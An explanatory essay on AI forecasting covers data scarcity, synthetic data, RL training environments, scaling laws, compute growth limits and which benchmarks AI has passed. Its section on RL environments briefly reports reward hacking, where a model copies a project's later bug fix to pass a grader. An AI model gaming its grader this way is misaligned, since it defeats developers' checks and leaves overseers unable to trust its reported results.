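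For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters took one public training recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes, which cover things like the network's design and how training adjusts it, ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an openly published model. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a scrape of the whole web, filtered by a program that learned to predict which pages improve a model. The experimenters trained new models on combinations of recipe and text, using amounts of compute from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and picked the best model size for each. Prediction error is not comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. They worked out how much less compute each newer recipe or collection needed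 to match an older one's score.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, or 1.51-fold a year, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24-fold a year. The experimenters describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding them explains 88% of the variation in scores. But independent savings should multiply to about 44-fold, and the 2025 recipe and text together saved only about 15-fold, so the gains seem to overlap more than that description suggests.

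The experiment was also very small. Its largest training run used 10¹⁹ FLOP, one 50-millionth of the compute used for Grok 4. By the 20-to-1 rule, that is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the smallest collection, has about 9 billion tokens, so the experiment measured the quality of text without testing what happens when good text runs short. The experimenters warn that a small model has little capacity and so benefits unusually from careful filtering, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality than with dozens of passes over the best text. Many improvements to training recipes also work by keeping very large runs from breaking down, so they don't help a model this small.

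If the result holds at larger scales, it complicates both sides' arguments. People who see no barrier often extrapolate a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. Much of that gain may have come from better selection of a fixed stock of web pages, and developers can only pick out the best pages once. The AI Futures Project's assumption that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms would then matter more than its forecasters' brief treatment of it suggests. People who expect data to run out rely on counting tokens, which misses most of what has improved. Testing which text helps a model is also routine, measurable work that AI agents could soon do at scale.

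### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. By early 2024 OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. It is uncertain whether a model can learn anything from such text.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text the previous one had written, and the output became steadily more uniform and less realistic. They called this model collapse. It happens partly because rare things drop out. Suppose an unusual expression appears in one document in 10,000, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. If it writes 10,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression, in which case the successor cannot learn it. Over several generations, more and more unusual material disappears.

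Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) later found that models did not collapse if developers kept the human text and added the synthetic text to it. Developers have no reason to throw the human text away, so they can easily avoid the collapse seen in the original experiment. Avoiding collapse does not guarantee progress, however. Villalobos and colleagues note that repeated training on synthetic text can still bring diminishing or even negative returns.

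Synthetic text avoids much of the problem when a model produces it by rewriting existing web pages as clearer explanations or as questions and answers, because the facts still come from people. According to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, training on BeyondWeb, a dataset of this kind, was 7.7 times faster than training on raw web text. Ordinary filtering also improves on raw web text, so that figure probably overstates what rewriting adds.

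Companies also use large models to train smaller ones, a method called distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a variant in which DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and acting as an agent, then had a single model write its own answers while training moved its probabilities closer to those of the specialists. Distillation works well, but it passes on abilities that some model already has. DeepSeek's specialists had to get theirs another way, partly through reinforcement learning.

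### Images, video and private messages

Epoch AI has published quite different estimates of how much images and video would add to the supply. Villalobos and colleagues converted them into tokens, at about 30 for each image or second of video, and concluded that there was too little to prevent a shortage. Another Epoch AI estimate, which also counted audio, found that such material could plausibly triple the available data. *AI in 2030* puts the increase at tenfold or more. By the square rule, three times the data is enough for nine times the compute, which is less than a year and a half of growth at the current pace. Ten times the data is enough for less than three years of growth.

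These figures assume that a token of video teaches a model as much as a token of text, which nobody has shown. When *AI in 2030* came out, models were still worse at answering questions about pictures than about text. Developers are using the material anyway. Moonshot AI made *Kimi K2.5* (2026) by training an earlier model further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text, roughly as many as that model was originally trained on.

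Private text is another large reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that using all of it would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half. But using this text would seriously violate users' privacy, its quality is probably low, and competing companies own different parts of it. Paying ten million people to type new text all day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

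### Practice in place of text

Paying people to write problems yields far more training data than paying them to write prose. *AI in 2030* estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers. From these, the model generated trillions of tokens of attempted solutions and learned from them, which is about 100,000 tokens for each one that people supplied.

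Models practice in what developers call an RL environment. It consists of software the model can act in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, together with tasks and a grader that scores the result. A task might be to build a table of revenue by region from raw sales figures, and the grader would compare that table with a reference answer. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack can cost $300,000. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At those prices, $1 billion spent entirely on tasks would buy between half a million and five million of them.

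Mathematics and code came first because a program can check the answers. When a model solves a problem on only 2% of its attempts, it has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 tries. A reliable checker finds that success, and training can then reinforce it. The checker adds information the model did not have about which attempt was right, so the model can learn from its own output without simply copying its own mistakes.

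An unreliable grader quickly spoils this. Suppose the same model gets 20 of 1,000 attempts right, and the grader wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. It then passes 49 wrong answers along with the 20 right ones, so most of what training reinforces is wrong. A 5% error rate would be quite good for grading legal briefs or business plans. On harder tasks the model gets fewer answers right, so wrong answers make up a larger share of those the grader accepts.

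Models also learn to exploit a grader's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look through the project's later history and copy the fix a programmer eventually made. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named reward hacking as a top concern, and said the main difficulty in expanding was maintaining quality while managing more and more task writers. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments that train models to resist attacks, says he can hire only a limited number of top experts to write these environments.

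The range of checkable work is growing, though. Barber and Denain found rapid growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and language models now grade some work against a written list of criteria. Transformer reports that the companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute, so they could spend several times as much on data if it became the tighter limit.

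### What the sceptic of 2023 expected

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents this dispute as a dialogue between an invented sceptic and believer. It was written before anyone outside the AI companies knew whether models could learn from practice instead of text. The sceptic said that high-quality text would run out in 2024. Extrapolating from pretraining, he also thought that training an AI to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP, which would require 100,000 times more data than existed.

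The 20-to-1 rule gives 580 quadrillion tokens for a 10³⁵ FLOP run, so the sceptic must have assumed a stock of about 6 trillion tokens. With a stock of 300 trillion, the shortfall is about 2,000-fold, which would still be hopeless if pretraining were the only route. But AI agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, when the largest known training run was 200 million times smaller than that. The sceptic was probably right that nobody could get there by pretraining on human text alone, but wrong to treat that as the only way.

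The believer expected reinforcement learning to make up for the shortage of data. Once a model gets something right one time in a hundred, developers can reward those successes until it is right ten times in a hundred, then ninety, and then move on to harder problems. The sceptic answered that reinforcement learning could bring out abilities a model already had, but that nobody had shown it could increase them. The sceptic's view was a reasonable reading of the public evidence in December 2023.

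OpenAI released o1 nine months later. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026; this is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis) were reporting that major gains in ability came from spending more compute on reinforcement learning. For a while, a sceptic could still argue more narrowly that this training made good answers more likely without making new ones possible. The evidence came from Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), cited in *AI in 2030*, who gave models many attempts at each problem and found that a model could solve as many problems before reinforcement learning as after it. The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to maintain that this limits what AI can do. A model might in principle have found a long proof by chance before the training, but if that would have taken more attempts than anyone could ever run, the training gave it a new ability for practical purposes.

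So the believer was right about mathematics and code. Patel himself saw a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right. He thought that models would fall far short of AGI if synthetic data and self-practice failed. They have not failed, but it is much less clear whether practice on checkable problems makes models better at other kinds of work. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that training on them carries over less well to other abilities.

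### Work that nobody has recorded

In 2026 Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months to start a data company, because he had concluded that language models generalize poorly. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he argues that most economically important skills barely appear in existing datasets. He also doubts that training environments can fill the gap, since "most work is highly contextual and not easily encoded into a gradable environment".

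Recording experts at work would solve only part of this. A recording of a manager handling a difficult client shows one approach that seemed to go well, but not whether another would have gone better or lost the client. Reinforcement learning depends on comparing attempts, which is easier in programming because a programmer can run the code again with a different fix. Ho expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years. He will profit if they do, but others can check his example. He says that even OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only about 30% of the time on complex analyses in bioinformatics, which is computer work with plenty of public data.

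The Cambridge researcher Adam Hunt argues that models are becoming more specialized, improving at code and mathematics while stagnating or getting worse at writing and simple logic. He is about 40% confident of this. If he is right, we can infer little about the rest of the economy from the measured trends, which come mostly from software tasks.

Missing records matter less if a model can learn from few examples. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, expects AI that has automated its own research to find a learning method about as efficient as a person's. A small sample of human work in each field might then be enough, and he told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way" to supply it. His argument depends on Sutskever's missing principle, or something like it, being found soon. Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote the 2023 dialogue, now suspects that models will need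 "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field.

Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, thinks a lack of data will slow even the automation of AI research, because much of what researchers and chip engineers know has never been written down. If every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he expects that it would take months to collect enough data to begin training, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use such recordings would take longer still. He thinks delays like these would add several years to the process, which would make a forecast of AGI by 2031 wrong but barely affect one for the 2040s.

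## Do returns to scale diminish, and can growing compute make up for it?

Even if developers don't run out of data, they have to pay for computation, and each gain in performance takes more of it than the last. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about how steeply the required computation rises, and whether compute can grow and methods improve fast enough to keep up.

### What ten times the compute buys

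In the Chinchilla scaling law, everything above the floor E is reducible loss, made up of one term for model size and one for text. At the best balance of size and text, the two terms stay in a fixed ratio, so the cheapest way to halve the total is to halve each of them. With the published exponents, that means multiplying parameters by 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, and tokens by 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it has to grow about 91-fold. In general:

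$$L - E \;\propto\; C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx C^{-0.15}$$

Ten times the compute leaves about 70% of the reducible loss, and a hundred times leaves about 49%. Besiroglu and colleagues published corrected constants that give a somewhat more favorable exponent of 0.18, at which halving the reducible loss takes just under 50 times the compute.

The philosopher Toby Ord is much more pessimistic in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He starts from OpenAI's original 2020 scaling law, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. Halving the loss therefore requires doubling the compute 20 times, a millionfold increase. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers had already halved the error once with that much more compute. He said they might do it again, but after that it was probably "game over".

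Under the 2020 law, halving the whole loss takes a million times the compute. The 91 is the increase needed to halve only the part of the loss above a floor, which is the loss that scaling can't remove. The 2020 law has no such floor. The Chinchilla model had a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 was floor. Ten times the compute would lower its loss to about 1.87, a fall of 4%, whereas the 2020 law predicts a fall of 11%. Ord is therefore right that the newer law looks worse if we count the whole loss. But the floor comes from the unpredictability of human writing, so it seems odd to count it as a failure of scaling.

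Ord also points out that better algorithms don't change the shape of the curve. They cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, but the next improvement still takes the same multiple of compute as before. A computer scientist would call that poor scaling, but it matters less for forecasting a date, because steadily multiplying the inputs still produces steady progress. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before, which is enough to cut the reducible loss roughly in half. People noticed the difference both times. Ord accepts that AI's progress has been impressive over time, though not per unit of resources.

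### Loss is not ability

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, less than a quarter below that of GPT-3.5. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

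Nobody knows the floor for this code either, and it matters a good deal. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the reducible loss, and going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the rest. The second drop is only about half as large, but it takes the same multiple of compute. Pachocki likewise expects progress on the chart to appear to slow near the floor, while each small gain brings a larger jump in ability.

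Ability can also rise while the loss stays put. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki two weeks later. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures with which he illustrated this, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

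| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but came third in ability. There was a smaller mismatch among three versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The Chinchilla exponent is therefore a sound guide to how much more compute pretraining needs to reduce loss further, but a forecaster who uses it to predict intelligence will overestimate some gains and underestimate others.

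### Slow, then fast, then slow again

Tests scored as a percentage add their own distortion. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord reads the chart as showing that 100 times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. He finds a similar slope for other companies' models and for other tests.

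In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 80% is 4 to 1. A hundredfold increase therefore multiplied the odds by 16, and each tenfold step by 4. If the rest of the curve has the usual S shape, the same rule gives:

| Thinking, relative to the start | Score | Gain from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.5% | – |
| 10× | 6% | 4 points |
| 100× | 20% | 14 points |
| 1,000× | 50% | 30 points |
| 10,000× | 80% | 30 points |
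| 100,000× | 94% | 14 points |
| 1,000,000× | 98.5% | 4 points |

Each row shows the same improvement in the odds, but a reader who saw only the first two rows might conclude that the model would never learn mathematics, and one who saw only the last two might think progress had stopped.

Shukla (2025) makes roughly this second mistake in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*. Shukla fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and used 90% as a stand-in for AGI. On this curve, reaching 90% takes about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and reaching 95% takes 5.6 times as much. A further tenfold increase adds about 3 points around 10²⁶ FLOP and less than one point beyond 10²⁷. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

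The compute figure does not hold up well. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the curve's estimate for 90%, yet GPT-4 Turbo is far below 90% on Shukla's own chart. Models with similar compute can evidently differ a great deal in what they know. The 90% threshold for AGI is even weaker. Shukla anchored the curve to Claude 4.1, at about 10²⁵ FLOP, so that model was already close to the threshold in 2025, and it plainly wasn't AGI. Its successors can gain at most another ten points or so on this exam, whatever else they learn to do, so the flattening is real but mostly reflects the exam's maximum score.

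### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Ord's analysis of reinforcement learning is harder to rebut. In the second panel of OpenAI's o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in the compute spent on reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from about 33% to about 66%. This is half the slope of the first panel, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this, since a 10,000-fold increase raised accuracy on another version of the test from about 26% to 88%.

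Ord compares these gains with those from pretraining by using earlier estimates that 1,000 times more thinking improves a model about as much as 100 times more pretraining, which he counts as roughly one GPT generation. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does for the same gain, so it would have to grow a millionfold to match one generation. He thinks this is because reinforcement learning supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as next-token prediction.

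Companies could at first afford large increases in reinforcement learning because they were spending so little on it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total bill by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5, and each tenfold increase after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord thought in October 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 had reached equal spending and that others were close. Another millionfold increase from there would take a million data centres the size of xAI's, which has 200,000 chips, and five years of the world's electricity. The remaining option is to let models reason for longer, which companies have to pay for again with every answer. Ord's Oxford preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, therefore concludes that most further gains from reinforcement learning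 will come from longer and more expensive reasoning.

One reply is that Ord measured particular methods at a particular time, and companies have a strong incentive to find a form of reinforcement learning that wastes less compute. It is reasonable to hope they will, but the o1 chart covers only old methods, so it doesn't show whether they can.

Falling prices are a better answer to the worry about thinking time. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen between 5-fold and 13-fold a year. At those rates, an answer that needs 100 times more computation than today's would fall to today's price in two to three years. Some of the decline comes from competition between sellers, so it may slow, but the underlying compute cost seems to fall at least fourfold a year even on cautious assumptions.

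The value of an answer also varies enormously. Ord's example of waste is the preview version of o3, which used a great deal of computation on a puzzle that his ten-year-old could solve and that a person would do for less than $5. That isn't worth thousands of dollars. But the same kind of spending can be worthwhile if it solves a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, since nobody can solve it for less, and the AI results of 2026 include several such solutions. Poor scaling rules out using long reasoning for everything, but not for research, which is where people who expect fast progress want to use it.

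Ord's analysis has a mixed record as a forecast. He correctly predicted that reinforcement learning would come to use most training compute, so that it could no longer be scaled up with little extra compute. But he also believed that pretraining had stalled, and feared that developers might be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence. Developments in pretraining in 2026 make that look wrong.

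### The wall of 2024

The belief that pretraining had stalled dates from the autumn of 2024. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collects the reports. According to Bloomberg, Google's next version of Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations, and Anthropic had delayed its largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus. The Information wrote that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Anthropic then removed from its website the promise to release Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year".

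SemiAnalysis gave another explanation, that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed as well as the scaling laws predicted, but Anthropic had kept it in-house to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and grade that model's answers. Anthropic's prices make this plausible. It charged $75 per million output tokens for its older Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so if most of the larger model's ability could be moved into the smaller one, Anthropic had little reason to sell the larger one.

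For most of 2025, scaling still seemed to have hit a wall. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out in February. GPT-5, released that summer, was the first GPT model to use less pretraining compute than its predecessor. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI attributed much of this to a shortage of chips. Continuing the old pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have tied up at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for months, while customers and researchers also needed them. Reinforcement learning could improve models with less compute. Josh You also noted that making models a hundred times larger every two years requires ten times more capacity each year, a pace no company can sustain.

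Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued more generally in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that training compute had become an unreliable guide to performance, since smaller models kept overtaking larger ones. This is a good reason not to judge a model by its size, but a weak argument against continued progress, because a small model that beats a large one is also progress.

Progress sped up during the supposed stall. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

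Gains from pretraining then resumed. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the prediction losses of OpenAI's models barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except for the larger GPT-4.5. They dropped steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards, and an unreleased model's loss is lower still. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as confirmation of that claim from inside a closed company. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly due to how OpenAI measured it, because the company changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and had only a small amount of unseen code to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop, and a tokenization change made at GPT-4o could hardly explain a fall that began two years later.

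Anthropic's results point the same way. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models, which had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. It brought at least half a year's normal progress in about two months. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was back within a point of the old trend. In the spring, outsiders had no good way to tell whether Mythos Preview was a single large step or a sign of a faster pace. By December, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic had three unreleased models, and the one from November had a much lower loss than any model on sale and was clearly more capable.

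According to the same article, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often far less. Grok 4 used about five times that in 2025. The progress made in 2026 therefore doesn't support the idea that progress comes from ever larger training runs. Much of it must have come from better algorithms, better data and the experiments needed to find them, which also use compute but aren't counted in the size of the final run. People who said AI had hit a wall were wrong about progress, but closer to right about the size of training runs.

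People tend to think a curve is bending at whatever moment they look at it. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander describes a team from Wharton that fitted several curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026 and predicted that growth would level off. The next model released landed well above their curve. Alexander agrees that every exponential ends, but knowing this doesn't help a forecaster predict the year.

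### Naam's curves and the choice of axes

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam makes the most detailed recent case that diminishing returns will prevail. He grants that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But he estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, because every stage of the process has diminishing returns. He cites OpenAI data showing that the number of tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

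That comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Experiments run on chips, so a company can't run 124 times as many just because its agents write 124 times as much text. The count also doesn't measure whether the experiments were any better. But the comparison does show that agents don't remove the need for compute, which matters if compute growth slows.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), Naam extends the argument to many agents working in parallel. He thinks adding agents speeds up work but does much less to make harder problems solvable, and that the gains may stop altogether. To compare experimental results with hypothetical models that predict an intelligence explosion, he rescales each curve so that going from one agent to ten counts as one unit of gain, then extends the curves to a billion agents. The experimental curves end up orders of magnitude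 below those from the models.

Critics of this kind of chart object that its result depends on the choice of vertical axis. Ability has no natural unit, so a score of 60% in a mathematics exam doesn't mean 50% more mathematical ability than a score of 40%. An index built from many exams has the same problem. On Naam's rescaled chart, a measure that rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in agents gains 9 units by the time there are a billion, while one that rises as the square root of the number of agents gains about 14,600. Two measures of the same agents' ability can follow these different patterns.

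Whether returns seem to diminish can depend on the unit used to measure capability. Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year, while effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, which looks like diminishing returns. But Naam quotes a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that 5 points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, 14 points are 2.8 doublings, so the time horizon grows about sevenfold a year. It doubles whenever effective compute grows about 2.4-fold, so returns measured by time horizon hardly diminish.

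Neither axis is the correct one. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will bring linear growth in ability, exponential growth or something in between, and it isn't clear that any experiment could settle this without first choosing a unit of ability. A forecaster can mostly avoid the question by defining the milestone as a particular point on the index. The forecast then depends only on how many points remain and how long each one takes, whatever the scale of the axis. The objection does less damage to Naam's claim about parallel agents, because changing the scale doesn't solve a problem that stays unsolved however many agents work on it. The Navier–Stokes result, widely credited to a swarm of about 10,000 agents, suggests that the limit on what more agents can do is at least further away than it seemed, although mathematics is one of the fields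 where Naam expects AI to be superhuman.

### How long the inputs can grow

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030. Electricity was the tightest limit, at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, because a run of that size needs several gigawatts, probably spread over more than one site. The supply of advanced chips allowed about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and data, including images and video, allowed about 2 × 10³⁰. Latency was the loosest limit, at about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP for a run of a few months, because training steps must run in sequence and each takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work.

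The lowest of these limits, electricity, is 400 times the compute of Grok 4. If the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year, as training compute has tended to, it would reach that limit in early 2029. But Epoch AI's measurements from October 2026 suggest a slower pace. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now doubles about every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the largest run grew only 2.5-fold a year from Grok 4, it would not reach the electricity limit until about the start of 2032.

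*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) helps explain why the world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips fairly easily. Text to train on and customers also already existed. Once an industry has switched its factories over, making more chips requires building more factories, which takes years.

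Money is the next constraint. Investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the most expensive training run costs $10 billion in 2028, as Benjamin Todd expects, and that cost then rises at the same rate, the most expensive run in 2033 will cost about $1 trillion. No company could pay for that out of current revenue. But revenue at the leading companies has lately been growing faster than investment. Ord himself allows that returns in dollars could scale far better than returns in accuracy, in which case revenue from each generation of models might fund the next until growth reaches a physical limit. So whether the money runs out depends mostly on whether the models become useful enough to bring in that revenue.

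Politics is harder to extrapolate. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and Political Wire reported that they sided against the data centres in nearly every one. A developer who loses a vote can try another town or country, so for now votes like these delay growth more than they cap it. They would matter much more if whole states adopted similar restrictions.

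AI companies have also begun to propose limits on themselves. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. He expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but doubts that loss is the right one. As the table above shows, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. IT之家 reports that he would also measure finished models and have companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. These proposals aren't binding yet. If they were, AGI could come later than any technical trend suggests.

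### What slower growth would look like

The two halves of the question can now go together, using the yearly growth rates from Genewein and colleagues (1.5-fold for compute per dollar, 2.5-fold for investment and threefold for algorithms). The 91-fold increase that halves the reducible loss is also close to the step from one GPT generation to the next. The table shows how long that step takes if one or more of the inputs change pace:

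| Assumption | Effective compute, growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase | Time to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 11.3× | 11 months | 1.9 years |
| Compute grows only as fast as chip sales (2.5×) | 7.5× | 14 months | 2.2 years |
| Investment stops growing | 4.5× | 18 months | 3.0 years |
| Investment stops growing and algorithms improve only 1.5× a year | 2.3× | 34 months | 5.6 years |
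| Investment stops growing but algorithms improve 9× a year | 13.5× | 11 months | 1.7 years |

Progress continues in every row of the table. Even if investment stopped growing tomorrow, better chips and algorithms would still deliver a GPT-sized step every three years. The rows differ in how many steps fit into a five-year forecast, from nearly three in the top row to less than one in the fourth. A slowdown in investment therefore matters much more to the forecast if AGI is three steps away than if it is one.

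The slowdown so far, from the first row to the second, adds only about four months to each step. The larger risk is that the inputs slow down together. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips, so a freeze in investment would probably also slow algorithmic progress and push the result towards the fourth row.

The last row describes the opposite case, in which AI doubles the speed of algorithmic research. This doesn't require the runaway feedback that Naam doubts. To make up fully for frozen investment, algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold a year instead of threefold, so research would have to move about 1.8 times as fast. METR estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by about that much, but the estimate covers only one company, during a period when its supply of chips was still growing. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's steep gains in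 2026 mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, but he thinks AI could produce a great many new pretraining ideas as soon as 2027.

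## What became of the obstacles people named

More data and scale bring AGI closer only if they enable AI to do things it can't yet do. The 2023 argument was that any known obstacle would be overcome within six months of real effort. Nearly four years later, enough time has passed to check this against the abilities people said AI lacked.

Developers rarely announce when they begin serious work on a problem, so most of these start dates are when a test was published or when someone clearly stated that AI lacked the ability.

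| Missing ability | Named or first tested | Fell | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 2019 | Late 2024 | About 5 years |
| Harder puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months |
| Games without instructions (ARC-AGI-3) | March 2026 | September 2026, with helpful software | 5 months |
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | November 2024 | September 2026 | 22 months |
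| Research-level problems (FrontierMath Tier 4) | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months |
| New mathematical discovery | November 2025 | September 2026 | 10 months |
| Long tasks done by agents | Early 2023 | December 2025, for coding | Almost 3 years |
| Truthfulness | Early 2023 | Not yet | Over 3½ years so far |
| Robotics | Early 2023 | Not yet | Over 3½ years so far |
| Learning on the job | August 2025 | Not yet | 16 months so far |
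| Paid remote work | October 2025 | Not yet | 14 months so far |

The seven obstacles overcome so far took a median of 14 months, more than twice the six months claimed in 2023. Counting the four that remain can only raise that median, which is rough because several rows are versions of the same test. Four consecutive 14-month delays would still fit within five years. The obstacles that have already lasted almost four years are a bigger problem for the argument.

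### Puzzles and games

The ARC tests have the longest history. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the original puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and that similar programs dominated for three more years. In 2024, the best competition score rose from 33% to 55.5% during a contest with over $1 million in prizes. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) concluded that new ideas were still needed. OpenAI had just introduced one with its reasoning models o1 and o3, which the foundation credits with the first real progress by language models on such puzzles.

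ARC-AGI-1 therefore lasted five years after its publication, but less than a year after the first large prize was announced. The shorter period may be closer to what people writing in 2023 meant by effort, although the successful method came from general research on reasoning, not from the contest.

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each, ten times as long as the originals. That May, o3 scored 53% on the old set and 3% on the new one, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that by December the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles by adding its own software to GPT-5.2. In human trials described in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the average person scored 60%, though panels of people solved every puzzle. GPT-5.6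 passed a stricter threshold, 90%, in July 2026, 16 months after the test came out.

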